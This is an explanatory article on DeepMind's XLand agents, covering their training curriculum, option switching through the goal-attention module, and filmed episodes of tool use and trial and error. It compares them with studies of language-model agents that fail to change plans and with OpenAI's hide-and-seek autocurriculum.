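# Cooperation Between AI Agents in Simulations of Tool Use and Option Switching

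## How the agents were trained and tested

In July 2021, the AI company DeepMind announced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which it trained agents to play a wide range of games. Earlier game-playing systems had usually learned a single game, such as Go or StarCraft, and had to start from scratch to learn another. The XLand agents practised on hundreds of thousands of games and then scored in games they had never encountered, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, also reported that trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use, option switching and cooperation had emerged during training. No reward or instruction named these behaviours; the agents were rewarded for things like standing near a purple cube.

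Experimenting, using tools and switching between options all help an agent get its own reward, so an agent trained to score in everything unsurprisingly learns them. Cooperation also involves another agent's reward. If it too is a by-product of general capability, that would be good news for a world with many AI systems. But the agents may have cooperated because of something particular in their training games, or what they did may not really count as cooperation. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the agents could perceive, what earned them reward, and which agents they trained with.

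### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being shown correct actions. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than usual more likely, and other actions less likely.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. In XLand, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which turns everything the agent has observed so far in a game into a probability for each possible action. The same network also produces a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward the agent will collect from that point on. The training algorithm needs these estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Researchers can also plot them over the course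 of a game to see when the agent's predicted reward rose or fell.

### Worlds, gadgets and goals

A program builds each XLand world as a walled arena of floor tiles and ramps at several heights, following rules that keep the playable area connected. Even a nine-by-nine-tile arena has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. The program then scatters movable black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over the arena. These roll, fall and get in the way much as real objects would. Up to three players take part, and each can carry objects and has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. In the best-known case of tool use, an agent used this gadget to hold a slab still long enough to climb it as a ramp. The tagging gadget makes an object or another player vanish for three seconds and then reappear where it started.

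An episode, meaning one play of a game, lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. At every step a player receives a small image of 72 by 96 pixels from its own viewpoint, some readings about its movement and whatever it is holding, its own previous action, and its goal. It then chooses among 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, grabbing and using its gadget. The reward for that step is 1 if the player's goal holds at that moment and 0 if it does not. An episode's total therefore lies between 0 and 900 and measures time: it pays to reach the desired state early and to stay in it. Formally, training pushes the policy to maximise

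V = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, E stands for the average over everything random in the game, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Stooke and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A reward 100 steps away, about thirteen seconds of play, then counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the policy never receives the reward as an input. While playing, an agent must work out from its images whether it has succeeded. Agents also cannot send messages or see the goals of their co-players (any other agents in the same game, whatever their goals). To help a co-player or keep out of its way, an agent must rely on watching how it moves.

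Goals have a fixed grammar. The basic unit is the predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false at any given moment. XLand's predicates come from four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) applied to players, objects and coloured floors, 212 predicates in all, each of which can also appear negated. "Near" has an exact meaning, for instance: within one metre, where a player stands 1.65 metres tall. Predicates that must hold together form an option, and a goal is a list of options, any one of which earns the reward. Stooke and colleagues give this example: hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Write A for "I am holding the purple sphere", B for "I am near the yellow sphere", C for "I see the opponent" and D for "the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere". The goal is then

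(A and B) or (B and C and D),

and with 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is the smaller of AB + BCD and 1. Fulfilling both options at once pays no more than fulfilling one. Both contain B, so an agent standing next to the yellow sphere is already part of the way along two routes. With three options of three predicates each, this grammar yields more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

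Players' goals in a game can align or conflict. To measure this, Stooke and colleagues list every combination of true and false for the predicates and discard those in which no player earns reward. The game's cooperativeness is the share of the remaining combinations in which every player earns reward, and its competitiveness is the rest. A game in which both players want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere is fully cooperative. Hide and seek is fully competitive because the seeker earns reward exactly when the hider does not.

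The measure gives odd results between its extremes. Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to be near a yellow pyramid. Of the four combinations of met and unmet goals, one rewards neither player, one rewards both and two reward only one. That makes the game two-thirds competitive, although the players may have no reason to interact. "Competitive" in XLand covers unrelated goals as well as conflicting ones.

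The training games ranged from fully cooperative to fully competitive, so the agents could meet games in which they and a co-player earned reward together. No reward was specifically for cooperation, and in that sense the agents weren't taught to cooperate. But when two players share a goal, an agent that pursues its own reward also helps its partner, and ordinary reinforcement learning will strengthen behaviour that helps both.

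### How training proceeded

Each task in XLand is a game played in a particular world with particular co-players. Training on random tasks barely works, because an untrained agent never scores in most of them, which leaves it nothing to learn from, and can score in others by standing still. DeepMind's solution was a set of nested processes, the innermost working over seconds and the outermost over days.

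The innermost process is the reinforcement learning already described. DeepMind's team also trained the network to predict which of its goal's predicates are currently true, and added a goal-attention module that estimates a separate value for each option.

Around this sits the task generator, which proposes new tasks and filters them. Before a task enters an agent's training, the agent plays ten trial episodes of it, and so does a control policy that picks its actions at random. The task gets in if it passes three tests:

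1. The agent rarely scores high on it already.
2. The agent usually does better than the random policy, by some margin.
3. The random policy does badly.

The first test removes tasks that are too easy for this agent, the second removes tasks that are too hard, and the third removes tasks that are easy for anyone. In one example setting from Stooke and colleagues, the agent would have to beat the random policy by at least 2 points of reward in all ten trials. Another would exclude any task in which the agent had passed 450 points even once. Because of the second test, an agent practises only tasks where it has already started to get something right. Tasks where it has had no success are postponed until skills from other games make a first success possible.

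Thresholds that suit a beginner will not suit an expert, so population-based training also changed the thresholds as the agents learned. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds and stream of tasks, and at regular intervals the system compared them on a separate set of validation tasks. In the later stages, it compared their scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, which covered the tasks an agent was bad at as well as a typical one. If one agent was at least as good as another at all three percentiles, and better overall, the system replaced the weaker agent's network and thresholds with copies of the stronger agent's, making small random changes to the thresholds. This selected directly for breadth, because an agent that excelled at a third of the games but failed at the rest could not win the comparison.

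At the outermost level, training ran through five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before, a technique called distillation. For the first four billion steps, an extra training signal pulled the new agent's action probabilities towards those of its teacher, but only when the new agent was not already collecting reward. The new agent therefore copied how its teacher found reward and was free to improve on the rest.

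The first two generations also learned from an altered reward. Once an agent had satisfied its goal, the goal flipped to its opposite, then back again, and the agent earned reward for each flip. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that cannot see its reward has a reason to stay still, because touching anything may disturb a state that earns reward. The altered reward removes that reason. Stooke and colleagues call it "self reward-play" because the agent in effect competes against itself, alternately satisfying the goal and undoing it. Unlike ordinary self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself, it involves only one player. Agents trained this way got some reward in 91 percent of the test tasks but played many of them poorly. From the third generation on, training went back to the ordinary reward.

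The agents trained with a pool of co-players. The pool began with one that did nothing and one that moved at random, and the best agent of each generation then joined it. Agents therefore practised with their predecessors, never with copies of themselves. Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from two tests. In one, an agent could earn reward with either of two spheres, one of which its co-player also wanted. The other was a version of Chicken, a game in which each player gains most by dominating a partner that gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. For these tests, the researchers took 13 checkpoints of the fifth-generation agent, saved every ten billion training steps, and paired each one with every other and with itself. None of these pairings had occurred in training. Later checkpoints more often left the contested sphere to the co-player. In Chicken, they cooperated more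 with copies of themselves but dominated early checkpoints.

### The drift towards competition

Because the filter responds to how well an agent is doing, the mix of tasks changed as the agents improved. From the third generation on, the co-players in the accepted tasks were much stronger and the games more competitive. Goals also had fewer options, and more predicates had to change before anyone could earn a reward. Stooke and colleagues attribute this shift entirely to the agents' performance. It probably happened because games in which the other player is weak or wants the same thing become easy first, and the filter then drops them.

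A growing supply of cooperative games is a poor explanation for the later checkpoints' greater readiness to give way, since the games were becoming more competitive on average. This is limited evidence, because average competitiveness can rise while plenty of cooperative games remain. Given how XLand measures competitiveness, a more competitive game may also be one in which the players do best by leaving each other alone.

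The researchers also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. Task generation mattered most. In a set-up resembling the third generation, with 20 billion steps of training, removing only task generation cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65 percent. Replacing population-based training with a plain trial of eight fixed settings lowered the score by about 20 percent, and also removing the goal-attention module lowered it by roughly another 30 percent. Early training was even more sensitive to removals. With task generation and the flipping reward, agents reached some reward in 84 percent of tasks after 16 billion steps; with neither, they learned nothing useful. Training in successive generations also helped. When the team trained the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, the fifth still performed better.

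The agent's general capability depended on a curriculum that kept adapting to it, as well as on reinforcement learning and a large supply of games. The curriculum also determined what kinds of other agents it played with, which makes it harder to attribute the cooperation simply to general capability.

### Scale and scores

DeepMind's plain-language account, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), gives totals of about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, combined into 3.4 million tasks. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps. At 900 steps per two-minute episode, that is about 220 million episodes, or about 850 years of continuous play.

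The main test was zero-shot, meaning that the agents faced tasks they had never trained on and did no further learning during the test. The team built 1,678 pairs of a world and a game and played each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. It kept these games and worlds out of training, and also rejected any training game that differed from a test game only in the colours of the objects. The test tasks used the same physics, kinds of object and set of predicates as the training tasks, so only the combinations were new. To test the agents on tasks further from their training, the researchers also wrote 42 by hand, many of a kind that the generator would produce very rarely or never.

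Raw rewards are hard to compare across tasks, because a perfect player might collect nearly 900 points in one and a handful in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's reward by a reference value for the game, the reward achieved by the best mixture of a set of already trained players. (This is the value of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) They looked at the whole spread of these normalised scores instead of the average, which can hide complete failure on a minority of tasks.

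The final agent had three headline results on the test set:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 95% | The agent earned at least some reward in 95% of tasks |
| 10th percentile | 82% | In nine tasks out of ten it reached at least 82% of the reference |
| 50th percentile (median) | 112% | In half of the tasks it reached at least 112% of the reference |

After the second generation, the corresponding figures were 91, 23 and 79 percent. Later generations added few tasks in which the agent could score at all, but they greatly improved its play in tasks it had played badly.

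The reference scores come from other trained agents, several of which had learned only on simpler versions of the tasks. A median above 100 percent means that the final agent beat these agents more often than not. How close it came to the best possible play is unknown for most tasks. On the hand-written tasks, it averaged 585 points, which is at least 65 percent of the optimum because no policy can exceed 900.

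The agent failed to score in 5 percent of the generated test tasks, but Stooke and colleagues found that those tasks were impossible. Nearly all of them required the agent to make a co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor, which a human player could not have forced either. One more was unsolvable because of a fault in the physics simulation. The agent scored in all the other generated tasks. It failed to score in six of the 42 hand-written tasks, three of which required leading another player to a chosen place.

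By its formal definition, the normalised score measures the agent's own reward against the least helpful mixture of co-players available, and does not measure how those co-players fared. An agent could therefore count as more generally capable in each of the five generations without the system ever checking whether its presence left anyone else better or worse off.

Agents have become more capable since XLand. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent built on the company's Gemini model that plays commercial 3D games from the screen image, copes with games it never trained on and teaches itself new skills. The model in *NitroGen* (2026) learned from 40,000 hours of recorded play in more than 1,000 games. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a system that generates an interactive world in real time, whereas XLand's program put tiles together. The XLand agents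 still have one advantage for the study of cooperation, because they had no human demonstrations to copy. SIMA 2 and NitroGen both learned from records of what people do, so if such an agent helps a partner, it may be repeating something it picked up from us.

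## Switching between options

Many XLand goals offer more than one way to earn reward, and the best way can change during play, for example when an object comes into view or another player takes the one the agent was heading for. Option switching means changing to another way of satisfying a goal during an episode because it now looks better. Of the four behaviours that DeepMind reported as emergent, it is the only one with a purpose-built part in the network.

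### What counts as a switch

An option in XLand is a condition on the world, such as "the black pyramid is on the orange floor", and doesn't specify how to get the pyramid there. The word has an older and more common meaning in reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) used "option" for a policy that runs over a stretch of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the parts of such an option: the situations in which it can start, the low-level policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. Researchers call this approach hierarchical because a higher policy picks the option and a lower one carries it out.

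This difference affects when an agent can switch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes the standard hierarchical scheme, in which the higher policy chooses again only after the current option has ended. An agent on its way to lunch, for example, keeps going until the stopping rule ends the trip. The XLand agent instead picks a new action more than seven times a second and can pursue any of its options each time.

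A change of course also doesn't count as option switching if someone has replaced the goal, because the old target no longer gives a reward and the agent has no options to compare. DeepMind tested this case separately.

Dithering doesn't count either. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots that shuttle between two positions without getting closer to their objective. This can happen when two choices are almost equally attractive and a small bias keeps changing which one the robot prefers. A small penalty for switching stops the shuttling. GOAT, the part of the XLand network that compares options, has no such penalty, but the reward rule should give some protection. Walking towards one object usually brings its reward closer and moves the alternative further away, so a small advantage tends to grow.

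### Why an extra option never hurts

Let V*(g) be the discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect under goal g, with the world and the other players' goals and behaviour held fixed. If g consists of the options g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, then

V*(g) ≥ max(V*(g₁), V*(g₂), …, V*(gₙ)).

Stooke and colleagues use "value consistency" to mean that a goal with several options is worth at least as much as its best option. The best policy for one option, g₁, collects at least as much reward under the full goal as under g₁ alone, because the full goal holds whenever g₁ does. The best policy for the full goal must do at least as well as that policy. The same argument works for every other option.

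The full goal can also be worth more than any single option. Suppose an agent earns reward for standing near a purple sphere or a yellow one, and in every world a wall blocks off one of the two, each with equal probability. An agent that can only go for one color scores in half of the worlds, while an agent that looks first and then chooses can score in all of them.

(The theorem as printed also gives an upper bound on the goal's value, by adding predicates to its options. That half is the wrong way round. An extra predicate can only make an option harder to satisfy, so the upper bound comes from removing predicates. The network uses only the lower bound.)

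### The goal-attention module

The goal-attention module, or GOAT, builds value consistency into the network. It sits after the agent's memory, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has observed. The summary takes no account of the goal. At every step, GOAT then does the following:

1. It uses the whole goal, and each option separately, as a query to pull relevant information out of the memory. It also draws on the network's predictions of which predicates are currently true. The result is one internal state for the whole goal and one for each option.
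2. It estimates a value from each state. For an option, this is the reward to expect if the agent pursued only that option until the end of the episode.
3. It converts the estimates into weights that add up to one.
4. It blends the states according to their weights, and the policy chooses an action from the blend.

The weight of state i is

wᵢ = exp(vᵢ/Z) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/Z),

where vᵢ is its estimated value, the sum runs over the whole goal and all the options, and Z is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the highest estimate dominates. Stooke and colleagues set it to 0.1.

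Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for the whole goal, 1.1 for option 1 and 1.4 for option 2. Dividing by the temperature of 0.1 gives 10, 11 and 14, whose exponentials are about 22,000, 59,900 and 1,202,600. The weights are therefore about 1.7, 4.7 and 93.6 percent, so the policy acts almost as if option 2 were its entire goal. At a temperature of 1, the same estimates would give weights of about 28, 31 and 41 percent, only a weak preference for option 2.

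These invented estimates violate value consistency, since the whole goal should be worth at least 1.4. Two additional training signals discourage such violations by pulling the whole goal's estimate and internal state towards those of the blend. If an option's estimate is accurate and exceeds the whole goal's, the agent would do better by acting as if that option were its goal. Moving the whole goal's state in that direction should then improve the policy, as long as small changes in the state produce small changes in behaviour.

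If training raises the whole goal's estimate to 1.5 and leaves the options' estimates at 1.1 and 1.4, the weights become about 72, 1 and 27 percent, so the whole goal's own state dominates. GOAT relies heavily on a single option mainly when the estimate for the whole goal has fallen below that option's.

For goals with more than one option, Stooke and colleagues found that the trained agent's estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as its estimate for every option about 90 percent of the time. This is partly a check that the extra training signals worked, because they encourage this result without guaranteeing it. It also means that the whole goal's state usually received the most weight. Much of the agent's preference for one option over another was probably already in that state, so GOAT did not have to supply it when the agent chose.

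### The pyramid and the sphere

The evidence for an actual switch is a single episode. The goal had three options, each with one predicate. Option 1 rewarded the agent when the black pyramid was near the yellow sphere, and option 3 when the pyramid was on the orange floor. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor, but the sphere was behind the agent. The estimate for the whole goal was closest to the estimate for option 3. The agent grabbed the pyramid and looked for a route to the orange floor.

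About 2.5 seconds into the episode, the yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for option 1 rose sharply, and the estimate for the whole goal then rose too. The agent took the pyramid to the sphere, collected reward and kept both objects in view.

The estimates make this episode much better evidence than a video would be. They changed when the sphere appeared, before the new course had brought any reward, which is hard to explain as aimless wandering. However, the researchers picked this episode, and they don't report how often the agent switches or how often it fails to switch when it should. They also didn't replay the episode without the sphere to see whether the agent would have continued to the floor.

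The switch also wasted at most a little walking, because both options needed the black pyramid, which the agent was already carrying. A harder test would require the agent to give up half-finished work that is useless for the new option.

### A new goal halfway through

For the test with replaced goals, the researchers took 500 tasks and lengthened the episode by half, to 1,350 steps. They gave the agent one goal for the first 450 steps, then replaced it with a different goal and scored only the remaining 900 steps. For comparison, they ran the same agent but wiped its memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun.

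The two versions scored almost the same. Whatever the agent retained from its first goal neither hindered nor noticeably helped its pursuit of the second, although one might expect it to have learned where things were after a minute in the world.

Every goal in this test had one option with one predicate, and the co-players did nothing, so the agent never had to choose between options. The result shows that the agent can respond to a new goal at once, which a good switch requires, but not that it can judge when to switch. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the position of GOAT explains the result. Because the memory doesn't depend on the goal, a new goal changes only what GOAT retrieves from it.

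### What the agent keeps track of

To switch well, the agent must also notice when an option it isn't pursuing has become more attractive. An analysis of the network's internal activity suggests that the agent is not very good at this.

The researchers recorded activity at 180,000 moments of play and sorted the recordings with a Kohonen network, which arranges similar patterns close together on a flat map, here one with 900 cells. If moments that share a property, such as the agent holding an object, collect in the same cells, then a moment's cell can be used to guess whether it has the property. The researchers treated a property as represented if these guesses were at least 80 percent accurate when moments with and without the property were weighted equally.

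By this standard, the network represented whether the agent was currently earning reward, which the agent can only infer from what it observes. It also represented whether the agent was earning reward and had correctly predicted every predicate in the option that earned it. The researchers examined three parts of the network, and none of them represented whether the agent had correctly predicted every predicate in the whole goal, including those in its other options. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent attends mainly to the option it is following.

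The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, since it shows that the map fails to separate moments when all the predictions are right from moments when some are wrong. The researchers don't report how often the agent is wrong about its other options, which would answer the question properly. If they are right, the agent should be good at taking an opportunity that appears in front of it, as it did with the yellow sphere, but worse at noticing that an option behind it has become easier.

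### What was learned and what was designed

Option switching is emergent in the sense that no reward was specifically for switching. But DeepMind's researchers gave the network a separate value estimate for each option, a fixed formula for comparing the estimates, and training signals that pull the policy towards the best one, so GOAT can be roughly described as "go for whichever option looks best now".

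The researchers designed the rule for acting on estimates of how good each option is, but the agent learned to make those estimates through training. The design doesn't specify what a yellow sphere looks like in a small image, or that a visible sphere is a better prospect than a floor the agent hasn't found a way to reach. An untrained network with the same module would compare meaningless numbers.

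A network without GOAT might also have learned to switch, since any agent that maximises reward under a goal with several options can gain from switching. The ablation doesn't settle this, because the scores that fell without GOAT covered all kinds of games, and GOAT may have helped in ways unrelated to switching. Counting switches in both networks would have been more informative.

Option switching is therefore the weakest of the four examples as evidence that general capability brings new behaviours. The network had no module comparable to GOAT for building ramps or making way for other players. However, GOAT could explain some behaviour that looks considerate. When an agent gives up a contested object for a free one, it may do so only because the free one had the higher estimate.

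### Language-model agents with failing plans

An XLand agent's goal lists its options, and GOAT compares them at every step. Language-model agents, in which a language model plans a task and operates software tools, usually have to think of the alternatives themselves and decide when to consider them. They can also typically read a written record of their earlier attempts as they work.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents respond when a plan fails for reasons outside their control. The agents solved problems by combining functions from a collection of more than four thousand. The best models could often identify the right function but struggled to form and carry out a backup plan, even with fewer functions to search.

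Some agents get stuck much more often than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a model labelled E kept restating a plan without learning from feedback in 55.3 percent of its runs, compared with 3.6 percent for one labelled F. Model F more often failed by giving up, so a low rate of repetition doesn't mean that an agent found a better approach.

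In a simulated household described in *AdaMEM* (2026), an agent searched 17 cabinets and 7 drawers for a butter knife without finding one. It could have consulted its long-term memory for other places to look, such as tables or shelves, but it judged that a new strategy was unnecessary and ran out of steps. This agent had to recognise that its plan was failing before it would consult its memory, whereas GOAT compares options whether or not anything seems wrong.

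*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small language models were to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. In every model tested, seeing the record of the failure made a repeat more likely. The study attributes this effect to the form of the record rather than to a failure to understand the error message.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the best-controlled test of whether earlier work keeps an agent on the wrong track. Agents had to answer questions about fictional people and organisations by searching a small set of documents. Before the agents began, the researchers inserted a record of ten search steps. These steps followed a dead end in one condition and covered irrelevant documents in another, with nearly the same length and format. An agent counted as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned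 mostly documents from the productive line of inquiry.

The dead-end record reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. The largest effect was in Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant record and 23.5 percent after the dead end. In the other seven, switching fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points but stayed above 80 percent. More capable models were not reliably less affected. Switching fell by 15 points in Anthropic's Opus 5 and by 6.7 in its smaller Haiku 4.5. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. In this respect the effect differs from the human sunk-cost fallacy, which psychologists have linked to personal responsibility for the original decision.

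None of these tests penalizes switching. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did so in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game from an earlier psychology experiment. The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). Each turn, the game offers a different amount of each kind. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, while taking another kind discards what is already there. Because the offers change gradually and sometimes suddenly, abandoning a half-full net is often the better choice.

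The researchers calculated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was as likely to leave as to stay. They call this the indifference point. It is zero for an ideal player, positive for one that stays too long and negative for one that leaves too early. The table gives averages.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
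| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it hardly ever switched. It stuck with its first choice throughout 30 of its 40 runs and switched once in each of the other ten. Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily and filled about half as many nets as people did. Qwen3 32B left at about the same point as people but chose less well afterwards, which may be why it filled fewer nets.

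Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the rankings are little guide to current systems. Gemini's results may resemble people's because it was trained on the original experiment's published data. Human performance is also a modest standard, since people too kept their nets for longer than they should have.

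## Simple tool use

The XLand agents' network had a part built for option switching but none for tool use, so tool use could be better evidence that general capability leads to new behaviour. That depends on what counts as a tool and how often the agents succeeded.

### What counts as a tool

Researchers who study animals have disagreed for decades about what counts as tool use. *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (St. Amant and Horton, 2007) starts from Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition, which became the standard. For Beck, an animal uses a tool when it uses an unattached object to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of itself, more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must be responsible for orienting it properly.

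St. Amant and Horton find the word "condition" in Beck's definition too broad. A chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has changed its own condition, but few people would call the hat a tool. In their definition, the user controls a freely manipulable object in pursuit of a goal, either to change a target through a "dynamic mechanical interaction", as when a stone cracks a nut, or to affect the flow of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick. Putting an object in a useful place is not enough. St. Amant later conceded in a piece for Oxford University Press that the new definition was no simpler than Beck's and that some of its terms, such as "goals", are hard to define.

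A definition close to Beck's works well enough for simulated agents. An agent uses a tool when it takes control of a movable object and uses it to change something else, including the agent's own position, in a way that serves its goal.

By this definition, pushing a box into a doorway to keep another player out is tool use, but pushing the same box aside to clear a path isn't, because the box is then only an obstacle.

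Experts disagree about whether standing on a box is tool use. Beck counted a chimpanzee that stacks two boxes to reach fruit as a tool user. St. Amant and Horton do not, because stacking and climbing are separate acts and neither is tool use by itself. They add that if the chimpanzee waited a long time between the two, it would no longer meet Beck's own requirement of holding the object just before use. Under the working definition, the chimpanzee is a tool user because it moved the boxes in order to climb them, whereas an agent that climbs a box already in the right place is not.

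Freezing a slab to serve as a ramp is harder to classify. If an agent leans the slab against a ledge, freezes it and walks up, the slab is a tool by the working definition, although St. Amant and Horton would call this preparing the surroundings. If the slab instead landed against the ledge by chance, the agent was not responsible for its orientation, and St. Amant and Horton explicitly exclude objects tossed at random. The agent would still deserve some credit if it froze the slab because it saw that it made a ramp.

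### The ramp in XLand

This last case is close to what happened in XLand. The agent's goal was to be near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led there. It had never faced this problem in training, where every floor was accessible.

Stooke and colleagues describe the episode as follows:

1. The agent moved around the block below the pyramid, apparently looking for a ramp.
2. It began to throw objects around.
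3. About five seconds into the episode, a slab that it had thrown came to rest partly on the upper floor, and the agent froze the slab there.
4. A moment later the agent had the pyramid in view with the frozen slab leading up to it, and its value estimate rose rapidly.
5. It walked up the slab and reached the pyramid.

Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned a general habit of stirring up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. In either case, the agent didn't set out to build a ramp, so the slab probably landed where it did by luck.

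The agent's behaviour after it froze the slab is more impressive than the freezing itself. The jump in its value estimate suggests that it recognised the slab as a way up. The training worlds contained many ramps, so it had probably learned that slopes lead to higher floors, but it had to apply this to a loose object. The freezing is harder to interpret because the estimate rose only afterwards. An agent that often freezes objects would sometimes freeze one in the right place by chance, and Stooke and colleagues don't report how often this agent froze objects to no effect.

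In its summary, DeepMind describes "glimpses of tool use" and acknowledges that the behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. Several clips in the summary show the agent reaching the same pyramid in different ways. These make it less likely that the result was a single fluke, but DeepMind does not give the number of failed attempts alongside them.

If aimless throwing and freezing produced a usable ramp in 2 percent of episodes, someone who recorded 100 episodes would have an 87 percent chance of filming at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). One filmed success proves that the policy can produce this sequence of actions in a world unlike those it trained in. To show that the agent builds ramps on purpose, the researchers would need its success rate over many episodes, and the rate of a comparison policy that throws and freezes just as often but at random moments.

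### Failures on similar tasks

The agent failed when it had to build several ramps in a row to climb multiple floors. If it could build a single ramp half the time, it should build three in a row in about one attempt in eight, assuming each was equally hard. Complete failure suggests that the agent could not reliably build even one ramp, although later ramps may be harder because a frozen object stays in place for only five seconds.

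The agent also had trouble with gaps. In these tasks, it had to build a way across a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. The agent scored in a version with a narrower gap, though the researchers don't explain how it got across.

Three of DeepMind's 42 hand-written tasks are labelled as tool use, and the agent scored in only one of them, the narrower gap. It never scored in the wider gap or in "Tool Use Climb 1", where it must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. Yet the climbing task sounds very much like the one the agent was filmed completing. A forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use?*, points out this contradiction and considers two explanations. The recorded zero may be a misprint, since a chart in DeepMind's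 summary appears to show some reward on a tool-use task. Or the listed task may require several ramps, and the agent may be able to manage only one.

The second explanation is plausible because Stooke and colleagues mention failures with several ramps, and this task is the closest match on their list. A third possibility is that the agent can succeed, but does so too rarely to have succeeded in the episodes used to compile the list. Without a published success rate, there is no way to tell.

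### Three cubes and trial and error

Another filmed episode is DeepMind's main example of experimentation. The agent was in a large open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. It had to get the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to line up the cubes with the purple one in the middle.

The goal is logically simple because it has three predicates, which can be true or false in eight combinations, and one of these earns the reward. Finding the solution by moving cubes is much harder because only a tiny share of possible positions produces that combination.

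The agent began by bringing the cubes together. After about ten seconds it looked at the result, in which the black and yellow cubes were too close together, and started rearranging them. It repeated this for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, inspected the cubes again and stopped moving them, although its value estimate still showed little confidence.

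Stooke and colleagues describe this as a possible fallback, in which an agent that cannot work out a solution directly plays with the objects and checks visually whether it has succeeded. The checking is an achievement because the agent never observes its reward. But "experimentation" can also mean learning from each failed attempt, and nothing in the episode indicates that one wrong arrangement helped the agent choose the next. Its behavior would look much the same if it shuffled the cubes at random and stopped at a good result.

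The same fallback could explain the ramp. An agent that rearranges its surroundings until it recognises something useful doesn't need to know in advance what a slab can do. This would work well when one lucky arrangement is enough and badly when the task needs several in a row, which fits the failures with multiple ramps.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

Two years before XLand, OpenAI reported tool use that was much harder to attribute to luck. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly generated walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

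Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned reward during this phase. Afterwards, each hider received +1 per step if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, while each seeker received the opposite. Players were also penalized for straying too far outside the play area, but no term in the reward involved boxes or ramps.

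The agents learned by self-play, so each improvement on one side created a new problem for the other. Baker and colleagues call the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum, and it went through six stages. The game counts below are from their paper, except for the last, which is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | Games played | New behaviour |
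|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers push ramps to the shelters and jump in |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
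| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach stage 4.

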